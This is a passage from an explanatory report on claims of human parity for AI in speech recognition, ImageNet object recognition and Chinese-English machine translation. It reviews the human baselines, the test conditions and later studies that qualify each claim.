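Stolcke and Droppo think people rarely confuse the two sounds because they are keenly aware of the difference. Xiong and colleagues attributed the machine's confusion to training transcripts that treated the sounds inconsistently. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the confusion added only about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate.

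The researchers also ran an informal version of the Turing test at a speech technology conference. Visitors saw the correct transcript of an utterance next to a human and a machine transcript, at least one of which contained an error, and had to say which was the human one. They were right in 188 of 353 attempts (53 percent), not significantly better than guessing. Most of the visitors knew the field, and the researchers had told them about "uh" and "uh-huh". But they judged single utterances without hearing the audio, so they had little chance to notice whether a mistake made nonsense of the conversation.

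### Commercial services on other speech in 2020

When Microsoft announced the 5.1 percent result in 2017, it said researchers still had to solve speech recognition in noisy places with distant microphones, for accented speech, and for speaking styles and languages with little training data. Two studies published in 2020 showed that the commercial services of the time were still far from handling ordinary speech.

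In *WER we are and WER we think we are* (2020), Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues ran three unnamed commercial recognisers on 50 real call-centre conversations (2.2 hours of speech). The error rates were 16.5, 17.9 and 19.2 percent. Calls about bookings were among the hardest, probably because they were full of dates, prices and names.

The same three services had error rates of 10.2 to 11.6 percent on Switchboard itself, about twice the best published figure. Szymański and colleagues attribute this partly to research teams usually cutting the test recordings into utterances beforehand, whereas the services received five-minute stretches and had to find the speech themselves. They also point out that research systems used language models fitted to this kind of conversation, while a commercial service has to handle any subject. Much of the gap between the parity claim and everyday experience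 therefore came from how researchers ran the benchmark. However, the study had no human baseline, so it can't show how far the services were behind people on these calls.

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It used 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip. The average error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Microsoft's service was the most accurate, at 27 and 15 percent, and Apple's the least, at 45 and 23 percent. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong is useless, the services failed on 23 percent of the clips from Black speakers and 1.6 percent of those from white speakers.

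Tests by Koenecke and colleagues suggest that the higher error rate for Black speakers came from the part of the system that matches sounds to words, which was probably trained on too little African American speech. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, and errors were more common in clips with more features of African American Vernacular English. Vocabulary was not the cause, since the services' vocabularies included 98 to 99 percent of the words that either group used. Grammar doesn't seem to have been the cause either. The researchers could not inspect the companies' language models, but three public models predicted the Black speakers' word sequences better on average.

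Four years after the parity claim, the services still got 19 percent of words wrong even for the white speakers, who were Californians talking to an interviewer.

### Listeners and machines in noise

Neither 2020 study measured human performance. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, did, using speech in noise. A 2016 survey of machine learning researchers had asked when machines would match a typical human on varied accents in noise. In the 2024 study, native British English listeners and several recognisers transcribed the same sentences. Some sentences had a steady background noise with the frequencies of speech and others had pub noise, at different volumes. Some of the speakers wore face masks.

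OpenAI's large Whisper model outperformed the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it matched them. The smaller Whisper model and Meta's wav2vec 2.0 did worse than the listeners. The sentences had no surrounding context and their words were hard to predict from one another, so the large model could not have outperformed them mainly by guessing.

Another experiment from the same year, *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024), extended the result to speakers with foreign accents. Whisper was the only one of four recognisers that matched or beat human listeners.

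Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, gave Whisper the kind of test that audiologists use on patients, which measures the ratio of speech to noise at which the listener gets half the words right. With German sentences in echoing rooms, Whisper needed a ratio at least 5.9 decibels higher than people did, which means the speech had to be almost four times as powerful for the same noise. In American English without echo, it performed like a person with mild hearing loss on unpredictable sentences, but the researchers estimated that it could also do better than people with normal hearing.

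People can use their two ears to separate a voice from its surroundings. That may be partly why a recogniser that does well with noise added to a clean signal does less well when the speaker is across a room.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Recognisers have improved since Whisper. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the broadest comparison, a leaderboard that covered 86 systems by March 2026. The best system, from the company Cohere, had an average error rate of 5.42 percent on eight English test sets, ranging from audiobooks to company earnings calls. The large Whisper model that had beaten Patman and Chodroff's listeners averaged 7.44 percent. On long recordings, the best system had an error rate of 7.32 percent.

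These averages are similar to the human scores on Switchboard, but they can't be used to judge parity, because the recordings are different and the leaderboard has no human baseline. They may also overstate the systems' accuracy, because developers can tune a model to public test sets. To address this, the leaderboard's host added almost 30 hours of private recordings in May 2026, including conversations and British, Indian, Canadian and Australian accents, according to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). The default ranking still excludes these recordings.

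*Too Good to Be True* (De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that machines now transcribe speech more accurately than typical listeners. In its experiment, 20 people transcribed recordings of about 11 seconds, which they could pause and replay. They got 4.9 percent of words wrong in clean recordings and 14.4 percent in noisy ones. Nvidia's Parakeet had error rates of 3.0 and 5.0 percent, and a fast version of Whisper had 1.9 and 5.9 percent.

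The participants were not professional transcribers, so these results don't show how a careful expert would compare. Whisper also failed in a way that people don't. On some recordings that the researchers had first put through noise-removal software, it got stuck repeating itself, and its error rate went above 2,000 percent. The averages conceal this because the researchers capped each recording's error rate at 100 percent when calculating them.

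Trained transcribers still seem to outperform machines on some material. In *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026), researchers compared machine transcripts of American radio with human ones. The machine differed from the human reference on 5.14 percent of words, while two human transcribers differed from each other on 2.57 percent. The researchers call the gap modest, though the machine's rate was twice the human one. Because the reference is itself a human transcript, some of the machine's differences may be matters of convention that human transcribers share. De Oliveira and colleagues avoided that problem by using recordings whose true text they knew.

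Accents still make a large difference. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, recorded 129 hours of role-played service calls in 14 varieties of English. No system could have trained on the recordings, because they were new. The most accurate of the 12 models, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, had these word error rates:

| Variety of English | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|
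| Australian | 4.7 |
| General American | 5.0 |
| Southern American | 6.4 |
| African American Vernacular | 7.2 |
| British | 9.2 |
| Indian | 10.3 |
| Singaporean | 10.9 |
| Scottish | 11.1 |

The error rate for African American speakers was 1.4 times that for general American. In Koenecke and colleagues' study, the best service's error rate for Black speakers was 1.8 times that for white speakers. The recordings are too different for an exact comparison, but both the errors and the gap seem to have shrunk. Each accent had only 10 to 16 speakers, so a few unclear voices could shift its error rate by a percentage point or more. No one measured how well an outsider would transcribe the Scottish calls, so the 11.1 percent error rate could be better or worse than a human's.

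Beaver cites average error rates of 32 to 59 percent for second-language speakers on the cloud services of 2021. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) reports error rates on second-language English 1.5 to 2 times those on native speech, and attributes the gap to the training data rather than the design of the models.

Recognisers do worst on voices that are rare in their training data. DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* (2026), a competition to build recognisers for children's speech, started from the view that existing technology "hardly understands" children. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026), which tested the severely impaired speech of one Czech person, shows how much a comparison with humans can depend on who is listening. Eight strangers could make out essentially nothing from the audio. Four of the speaker's assistants did better but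 still averaged 71 errors per 100 characters. The best assistant made 42, significantly fewer than a recogniser adapted to this voice. A machine could therefore be far better than a typical listener here and still not match someone who knows the speaker.

### Several speakers, and languages with little data

Most of this evidence concerns one person speaking at a time. In Microsoft's 2016 experiment, two of the worst results came from CallHome speakers who shared a telephone with someone else. The system treated each line as a single voice, and its error rates for these two speakers were 37.5 and 64.7 percent. Szymański and colleagues cite 2019 error rates of 46 to 73 percent for recordings of dinner parties.

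Newer systems are better, but it is hard to say by how much. The Open ASR Leaderboard's overall score averages results on nine hours of meetings with results on audiobooks and prepared speeches, so a good score is weak evidence about meetings. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* tested background noise separately and found error rates four to five times as high with a babble of voices as with music. A recogniser can filter out much of the music, but babble is harder to separate because it is also speech. In *CASPER* (2025), a collection of spontaneous conversations, Whisper's large model had an error rate of 31 percent on a sample of about two hours. Current systems would probably do better, since Whisper made almost twice as many errors as Qwen3-ASR on Beck and colleagues' calls.

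A useful record of a meeting also has to show who said what, which word error rate doesn't measure. The listening experiments of 2024 to 2026 don't test this either, so they can't establish parity for meetings.

The leaderboard also covers German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. The best system's average error rate on these five languages is 2.67 percent, about half the best English figure. The lower rate doesn't mean that systems are better at these languages than at English, because the recordings are all of people reading aloud, which is much easier to transcribe than conversation.

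All five languages also have plenty of training data. Meta's Omnilingual model accepts 1,676 languages, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy in the smaller ones. Hoffner and colleagues found that Whisper needed a speech-to-noise ratio 4.9 decibels higher in German than in English, even though German is among the languages with the most training data. The evidence for human-level speech recognition is still mostly about English, and Chodroff said in the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* that considerable challenges remained in almost all other languages.

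### Recognising words and understanding them

When Microsoft announced its 2017 result, it said that much work remained in teaching computers the meaning and intent of what people say, and called the move from recognising speech to understanding it "the next major frontier".

In an experiment reported in *What Do Humans Hear When Interacting?* (2025), 297 people replied to speech and then wrote down what they had heard. They attended to some kinds of word more than others, and the words they transcribed correctly differed from those that speech recognisers got right. People can evidently reply sensibly without registering every word, so a low word error rate is not necessary for understanding a conversation, nor is it enough to show understanding.

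Knowledge of language helps with transcription. Six of the ten best systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard in March 2026 transcribed speech with a language model first trained on large amounts of text. On *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, systems of this type did best on conversation, where speakers hesitate and restart and context is most useful. This could reflect some understanding of what the speakers mean, but a model that only predicts likely words would also benefit from context.

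In Patman and Chodroff's experiment, listeners who had missed part of a sentence tended to write down the fragment they had heard. Whisper usually wrote a complete, grammatical sentence, and was more likely than the listeners to fill the gap with something completely wrong. Word error rate misses this difference because it counts both as a few wrong words. But readers can see that a fragment is incomplete, while nothing in a fluent sentence shows them that the speaker never said it.

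## Object recognition: human and machine error on ImageNet and beyond

Microsoft claimed to have passed human performance at recognizing objects in photographs twenty months before it claimed to have matched it at transcribing telephone calls. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a top-5 error of 4.94 percent on the ImageNet challenge, compared with 5.1 percent for a human annotator. Other researchers later trained five people more thoroughly and accepted any correct label for a photograph. On that test, the best of the five outperformed the machines until at least 2020.

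### The challenge

ImageNet is a collection of about 14.2 million photographs in 21,841 categories. Its creators took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. The annual ImageNet challenge, which ran from 2010 to 2017, used only 1,000 of these categories, of which 590 are objects and 410 are animals or other organisms. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million photographs and submitted guesses for 100,000 more, whose labels the organisers kept secret. PASCAL VOC, the leading benchmark before ImageNet, had 20 categories, such as aeroplanes and cars.

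Errors fell quickly after 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won by learning its own visual features from the training photographs. Earlier winners had relied on features that people designed by hand. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives these winning scores:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A system with hand-designed features | 28.2 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 |
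| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25 |

### How the organisers measured human error

To compare GoogLeNet with people, the organisers built a web page that showed a test photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, from which a person chose five. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know that the right category was on the list. The organisers therefore relied on two annotators who practised first, as *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* explains.

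| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice photographs | 500 | 100 |
| Test photographs labelled | 1,500 | 258 |
| Annotator's top-5 error (%) | 5.1 | 12.0 |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error on the same photographs (%) | 6.8 | 5.8 |

GoogLeNet was therefore worse than one trained person and much better than the other. On the 204 photographs that both people labelled, the first annotator got 11 wrong and the second got 24 wrong, so harder pictures alone don't explain the second annotator's higher error rate. Practice is the most likely reason for the difference, though with only two people it could also be talent or patience.

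The well-known human error rate of 5.1 percent is that of the first annotator, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He writes on his website that people jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet" and that the job took a lot of learning about dog breeds. At the average pace of about one image a minute, his 1,500 test images would have taken about 25 hours.

People could do better than even his score. On the 204 shared photographs, at least one annotator was right in all but five cases, an error rate of 2.4 percent. Two people working together would probably do somewhat worse than that, because they would not always know whose answer to trust, but they might still have beaten GoogLeNet's 4.9 percent on the same photographs.

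Human and machine errors overlapped less on ImageNet than in Microsoft's speech experiment, where the machine and the transcribers made similar mistakes. Karpathy got 76 photographs wrong and GoogLeNet 102, but only 30 photographs were misclassified by both. Fine distinctions between similar species or breeds caused 28 of Karpathy's errors and 7 of GoogLeNet's. GoogLeNet made 22 errors on small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem or a quill in someone's hand, and 13 on photographs with colour filters. The organisers attributed none of Karpathy's errors to either cause. People can work out what a barely visible object is from its surroundings, for example that a few feathers near a writer's hand are probably a quill.

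### What "surpassing humans" meant in 2015

Microsoft's system beat Karpathy by 0.16 percentage points, a difference of two or three photographs in 1,500. Because his score is an estimate from a sample of that size, it has a standard error of √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500), or about 0.57 points, and his true error rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 4.0 to 6.2 percent. The result supports a claim that the system matched one trained person, but not that it surpassed him. Beating his score also took a combination of six networks, since the best single network had an error rate of 5.71 percent.

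ResNet, from the same four Microsoft researchers, had an error rate of 3.57 percent in December 2015. That is 2.7 standard errors below Karpathy's score, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. *Introduction to Computer Vision* says ResNet was the first to beat the human score. An earlier system had already reported a lower error rate than Karpathy's, but ResNet was the first of the two to beat him by a convincing margin.

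The February system had a perfect top-5 score in 113 categories. It could name a coucal, which most people would call a bird. It did worst on ordinary things: letter openers (49 percent error), spotlights (38 percent) and restaurants (36 percent). For one picture labelled "spotlight", its guesses included "stage", "microphone" and "acoustic guitar". All three are plausible at a concert, and a person might well have guessed them too. Some of the machine's errors, and some of Karpathy's, therefore came from a scoring rule that accepted only one label.

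The Microsoft researchers added that on everyday categories like those of PASCAL VOC, machines still made obvious errors in cases that are trivial for people. Shortly before, the organisers had forecast that people would soon beat the best systems "only by use of significant effort, expertise, and time", which proved a good description of the next five years.

### Why more categories make the task harder

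A long list of categories is hard for people because they have to remember what is on it. Karpathy made 18 of his 76 errors because he failed to consider the right category, and the second annotator made almost half of their errors for the same reason. Both could usually see that the label fitted once someone pointed it out. A neural network doesn't make this kind of error, because it computes a score for every category each time it classifies an image.

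Machines have a different problem because they need examples. The challenge supplied about 1,200 training photographs per category, but the full ImageNet averages 650, and rare categories have fewer. Categories also become harder to tell apart as their number grows. The challenge's organisers chose categories so that none contained another. The full collection has no such rule, so a system may answer with a broad category when the label is a narrower one inside it.

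Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported in 2012 that their network, AlexNet, had a top-5 error of 17.0 percent on the 1,000 categories of the 2010 ImageNet challenge. A slightly larger version had a top-5 error of 40.9 percent on 10,184 categories. Part of the increase arises because five guesses cover a much smaller share of the plausible names. Computing power was not the main obstacle to training on more categories. MXNet's *Training Deep Net on 14 Million Images by Using A Single Machine* describes training a network on all 21,841 categories in eight and a half days with four graphics cards.

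A human baseline for 21,841 categories would be almost meaningless. Karpathy needed hundreds of practice images to learn much of a list one-twentieth as long, so a low human score would mostly show that people can't memorise the list. A machine can therefore match humans easily on a very large category set, and doing so is weak evidence that it recognises objects well.

### New photographs and better-trained people, 2019 and 2020

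The systems in the next few tests are now old, but the tests changed how researchers interpret the 2015 result. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks that did well on ImageNet would do equally well on new photographs of the same kind. They collected 10,000 new test images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, using photographs from the same website and a similar period and giving online workers the same labelling instructions.

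Every network did worse on them. The best network's top-1 accuracy fell from 83 to 72 percent, and its top-5 accuracy fell from 96 to 90 percent. The six-point drop in top-5 accuracy is almost forty times the margin by which Microsoft's system had beaten Karpathy.

Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 photographs the sampling error is only about one point. Another suspect was overfitting to the test. Developers had been comparing designs on the same old photographs for years, and might have picked the ones that happened to suit them. The newest networks, which came after the most tuning, should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. Their results closely followed a straight line:

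new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, a network that scored 60 percent on the old photographs loses 13.6 points on the new ones, while one that scored 80 percent loses 11.4. The ranking of the networks hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, the networks recovered almost all of their original accuracy. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or tuned on and the data it is later used on. The shift here was small, and it occurred even though the researchers had tried to avoid it.

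It turned out not to affect people. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, spent a year comparing networks with five trained people on both sets of photographs. Top-1 accuracy is too strict for pictures of several objects, but top-5 accuracy can be too lenient, since ImageNet has exactly five kinds of turtle and a system that recognises a turtle can list them all. Three of the researchers therefore marked as right or wrong 182,597 answers that 72 networks had given for some 40,000 photographs. They found that 18 percent of the original photographs had more than one correct label. An answer counted as right if it matched any correct label.

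The five trained much more thoroughly than Karpathy. They practised on 3,000 photographs, with drills for dogs, monkeys and insects, and wrote a 400-page labelling guide. A dog-show judge helped with the hardest breeds. While labelling, they could look at 100 examples of each category, compared with Karpathy's 13. They then gave one answer for each of 2,000 photographs, half from each set, which took a median of 36 hours. The table shows the percentage they got right.

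| | Original photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 |
| ResNet-50 (2015 design) | 84.2 | 75.7 |
| Best network (FixRes) | 95.5 | 89.6 |

On the original photographs, the best network was about level with the trained people, though person E did significantly better (p = 0.037). On the new photographs, all five people beat it. The networks of early 2015 had scored 3 to 9 points below the five people, so by this measure machines had not matched even the weakest of them when Microsoft announced its result.

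The training and the scoring rule both changed between Karpathy's experiment and this one, and the study doesn't show how much each contributed. The five people tested were also the researchers, who had an obvious interest in a good human score. Three of them had seen the test photographs while checking labels, and they waited six months before the test to reduce the risk of remembering them. Persons D and E had never seen the photographs and still beat the best network on both sets, which makes memory an unlikely explanation.

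The difference was largest on ordinary objects. When the animal photographs were excluded, the best people got more than 99 percent right on each set, while the best network got 95 percent of the original photographs right and 89 percent of the new ones. All five people got the same ten photographs wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks got the same 27 wrong, 19 of which showed objects such as a cup or a nail.

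*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) argues that much of the drop in accuracy on the new photographs is only apparent, because more of them show several valid objects. That probably explains part of the drop, but Shankar and colleagues accepted every correct label and still found that networks lost 5 to 8 points, while no person lost as much as one point.

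### How long machines took to cross the human range

The choice of human also determines how quickly machines seem to have overtaken people. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and likely future of AI, divides progress on ImageNet into stages. Five people connected with the group tried the task without training, and their top-5 errors ranged from 11 to 26 percent, with a median of 19. AlexNet beat that median in 2012, with 15.3 percent for a version that used extra training data. The group took Karpathy's 5.1 percent as the trained human level, which ResNet passed in 2015. By this estimate, machines needed more than 14 years to match untrained people and only three more to match trained ones.

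Both figures are rough. The 14 years are counted from LeNet, a 1998 network that read handwritten characters, but an earlier or later starting point would be just as defensible. The three years depend entirely on using Karpathy as the trained human level. If we instead use the best person in the experiment by Shankar and colleagues, machines reached that level in 2020 at the earliest, so crossing the human range took eight years or more. That is still short compared with the time machines spent performing worse than anybody.

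### Unusual poses and distorted pictures

Photographs that people share online show objects in typical positions and places. This lets a network use shortcuts, patterns in the data that yield right answers without the skill the test is meant to measure. For example, it can learn that an object in a kitchen is probably a kettle. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built the *ObjectNet* test to remove such shortcuts. They paid online workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, using a phone app that randomly assigned the room, the object's orientation and the camera angle. They collected 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, including chairs lying on their backs and teapots seen from above.

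On the 113 kinds of object that appear in both datasets, networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. One version of ResNet got 29 percent right with its first guess. It recognised more than 60 percent of the plungers and drills but fewer than 5 percent of the plates. The difference in accuracy between the best and worst conditions was about 15 points for background, 15 for viewpoint and 20 for rotation. In the easier conditions the networks did almost as well as on ImageNet, so the unusual conditions seem to have caused most of the drop.

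Seven people scored around 95 percent, but Barbu and colleagues call this figure preliminary. They asked participants which objects were in the scene, and this may be easier than choosing from a list. Some of ObjectNet's labels are also doubtful, although *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that a substantial drop remains after accounting for them. Larger models have since recovered most of the lost accuracy. By 2022, the top prediction of Google's CoCa, which was trained on billions of images, was correct for 82.7 percent of images of the overlapping objects.

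Machines caught up sooner on distorted images. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos and colleagues (2021) tested people and networks on 17 sets of altered pictures and found that the best networks matched or exceeded human accuracy. The researchers showed people each picture for only 200 milliseconds because the networks process an image in a single pass, while people who look for longer can go back over what they have seen. The comparison is fair for a first glance, but people would probably do better with time to study a blurred photograph.

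The networks may also have seen similar distortions in their training images. *LAION-C* (2025) addresses this with synthetic distortions that models trained on web images have probably never seen, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic. People still beat most models on the mosaics, but the best models matched them or did slightly better. With partly hidden objects and altered brightness, models were usually more accurate than people. In 2018 people had been far ahead on tests of this kind.

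### The errors that remain

As scores rose, researchers began to suspect that the scores reflected quirks of the labels more than the systems' ability to recognise objects. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels and found that recent networks had improved much less than scores on the original labels indicated. Some of the apparent progress came from networks learning the labellers' habits.

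*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed by hand every remaining mistake of a few top models. The best models were then about 97 percent accurate when any valid label counted. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were correct answers that the labels had missed, while about 40 percent were obviously wrong to a human reviewer. The researchers collected 68 of the worst errors into a separate test, and the models of 2022 fell short of the near-perfect score that a good system should get on it. These findings matter for the parity claim because average accuracy understated what the models could do and also obscured a small number of errors that no attentive person would make.

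In the most thorough relabelling so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, the public set on which most researchers report their results. About 12 percent of the original labels were wrong. A third of the photographs showed objects from several of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and 3.8 percent showed nothing from any of them.

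In 2014 the ImageNet organisers estimated that about 0.3 percent of the labels were wrong, because they had noticed five errors among 1,500 photographs. They would have missed most of the difficult cases. For example, one photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper", and few people could have told that it wasn't one. Volkov and colleagues traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and found that the snake was a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost identical.

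### General-purpose models in 2025 and 2026

Until about 2021, the systems in these comparisons were mostly built to sort images into fixed categories. General-purpose language models that accept images can describe a picture, read the text in it and answer questions about it, but they are less accurate on ImageNet than systems built for classification. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent from Volkov and colleagues, excluding photographs that show none of the categories.

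| Model | Type | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.3 | 91.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | Matches images with text | 86.7 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 72.5 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | General-purpose | 71.0 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 4 | General-purpose | 69.5 | 74.9 |

Correcting the labels raised the general-purpose models' scores by 5 to 6 points but barely raised EVA-02's, probably because EVA-02 had learned ImageNet's labelling mistakes. The study's figures imply that EVA-02 gave the old, wrong label for at least a third of the photographs on which the two sets of labels disagree. The original benchmark therefore exaggerated the specialists' lead, and any comparison with people on the old labels would favour the specialists for the same reason.

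EVA-02 also depends more on the whole picture. On tight crops of each object, its accuracy fell to 58 percent, slightly below Gemma 4's 60 percent. Cropping removes the surroundings, but the cropped test also includes small objects that a model could ignore in the full-picture test. General-purpose models had another advantage on objects that could be identified only by reading text on them. GPT-5.4 got 87 percent of these right.

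The table has no human score, but the labelling work gives some idea of how people compare. In an earlier study, the same group looked at difficult photographs on which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, disagreed with the trained annotators. About half the time, the annotators accepted the model's answer, either in place of their own or alongside it. Volkov and colleagues conclude that a language model now labels images better than untrained online workers, and that a trained person working with a model does better than either alone. So by early 2026, general-purpose models were roughly as good as a trained non-expert at naming what is in a photograph.

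Vision-language models are weaker on fine distinctions, where specialized models had overtaken ordinary people by 2014. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) asked models to identify birds and other organisms at levels ranging from broad groups to individual species. All of them, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, became less accurate as the categories narrowed, and they struggled to separate closely related species. Most people would too, so this doesn't put the models below the average person, though it does put them below a good birdwatcher.

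Part of the weakness may come from the models' design. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design, in which an image network turns the picture into numerical features and a connecting layer converts these into a form the language model can use. Some detail seems to get lost in the conversion. In the species benchmark, a simple classifier identified 79.8 percent of birds from the original features of LLaVA, an older open model, but only 73.2 percent from the converted ones. Further training on bird pictures raised LLaVA's own accuracy to about 86 percent, so the design does not rule out fine-grained recognition.

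People are also good at recognising a new kind of object from a single example, and this skill was one of the milestones in the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum showed in 2015 that a program could match people on a narrow version of the task. When shown one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked to find its match among 20 characters, people were wrong 4.5 percent of the time and the program 3.3 percent. Photographs are harder, and current models are difficult to test fairly on them. A model trained on billions of web images has probably seen many pictures of almost any real object, so it may recognise the "new" object from memory. A convincing test would need objects that did not exist when the developers collected the training data.

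General-purpose models have done worst on visual tasks that need very little knowledge. *BabyVision* has 388 questions of 22 types that children aged 3 to 12 can answer with little or no help from language. The questions involve spotting small differences, following a line through a tangle, judging how shapes fit together in space and continuing simple patterns. Adults averaged 94.1 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model when the benchmark was published in January 2026, scored 49.7 percent, less than six-year-old children.

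That model dates from late 2025, so the score may understate what the newest systems can do. The questions also require an answer in words, which may hide some of what a model has picked up from the picture. Partly for this reason, BabyVision has a second version in which models answer by drawing. Still, a gap of 44 points is too large for the format alone to explain. Gemini can name many species that most adults have never heard of, but it is worse than a child who can't read at tracing a line across a page. A person who could name those species would certainly be able to trace the line, but the BabyVision results show that we can't safely assume the same of a machine with a high score on ImageNet.

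## Machine translation: the 2018 parity claim and later evaluations

In March 2018, seventeen months after its claim about telephone speech, Microsoft claimed parity in translation. Hassan and colleagues reported that bilingual raters scored their system's English translations of Chinese news sentences as highly as a professional's. Critics soon showed that the system scored lower than the human translation when professional translators did the rating, when raters read whole articles, and when the test used only texts first written in Chinese. The annual WMT campaign later adopted most of the critics' methods. Machine translation kept improving, and in 2025 the best system outscored the human translation in nine of the 15 language pairs that had one.

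### Microsoft's test on Chinese news

Hassan and colleagues used about 2,000 news sentences from WMT's 2017 campaign. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English version at a time, without the rest of the article, and scored from 0 to 100 how well the English conveyed the meaning. They didn't know whether a person or a machine had produced it. These were the average scores:

| English version | Score |
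|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 |
| New translation by professionals | 68.5 |
| Machine translation corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Sogou, a leading system of 2017 | 62.3 |
| WMT's own human translation | 62.1 |
| An online translation service | 56.0 |

The half-point difference between Microsoft's system and the new professional translation was not statistically significant, so the system had reached parity under the definition Hassan and colleagues used.

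The two translations that people wrote from scratch were more than six points apart. If Hassan and colleagues had compared machines only with WMT's own human translation, Sogou's system would have reached parity a year earlier. As with telephone speech, the date of parity depended on whose work the researchers used as the baseline.

### Whole documents in place of sentences

Some translation mistakes only become visible across several sentences. One test article described a service in the WeChat app for getting badly parked cars moved. Microsoft's system called it "Twitter Move Car" in one sentence, "WeChat mobile" in another and "WeChat Move" in a third. A rater who sees these sentences separately may find each acceptable, but someone reading the article would not know that the three names refer to the same service.

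Läubli, Sennrich and Volk tested how much this mattered in 2018. They asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's output with the human translation, either one sentence at a time or as whole articles. Some judged which version was more faithful to the Chinese, and others which was better English. The table gives the percentage of judgements in favour of each.

| Question | Text shown | Machine better | No preference | Human better |
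|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the Chinese | Sentence | 50 | 9 | 41 |
| Faithful to the Chinese | Article | 37 | 11 | 52 |
| Good English | Sentence | 32 | 17 | 51 |
| Good English | Article | 22 | 29 | 50 |

When the translators compared single sentences for faithfulness, the machine's lead was not statistically significant, which agrees with Microsoft's result. When they compared whole articles, they significantly preferred the human version. They also preferred the English of the human translation in single sentences, so missing context was only part of the problem. Hassan and colleagues had asked their raters about meaning, not the quality of the English.

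### Texts translated twice, and expert raters

About half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test had been translated from English. WMT used to collect articles in both languages, have each article translated into the other language, and use the whole collection to test both directions. Translated text tends to have a plainer vocabulary and to keep some of the original's sentence structure, so it is easier to translate back into English.

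Toral, Castilho and colleagues separated the two halves in 2018 and had people rank the translations again. The raters significantly preferred the human translation for sentences first written in Chinese, but showed no significant preference for sentences first written in English.

Some of their raters were professional translators, and the others were bilingual people without that training. The professionals saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations and agreed with one another more often. Careless rating, like a small test, makes real differences harder to detect, so it makes parity easier to claim under Hassan and colleagues' definition.

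The objections refuted the general claim that Microsoft's system translated Chinese news as well as professionals, but not the narrower finding that bilingual crowd workers scored the system's and the professionals' translations about equally when judging isolated sentences. The system also scored 13 points higher than the online service in the same test, a large advance.

### "Superhuman" scores in 2019 and the 2021 re-rating

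In 2019 WMT stopped using source texts that were themselves translations, and for some languages it let raters see sentences in the context of the document. Even with these changes, the organisers described Facebook's English-to-German system as superhuman and found parity for English to Russian and German to English. Toral repeated the evaluation in 2020 with more context and more proficient raters. He rejected the superhuman claim and both parity claims, but did not reject the weaker claim that English to German had reached parity.

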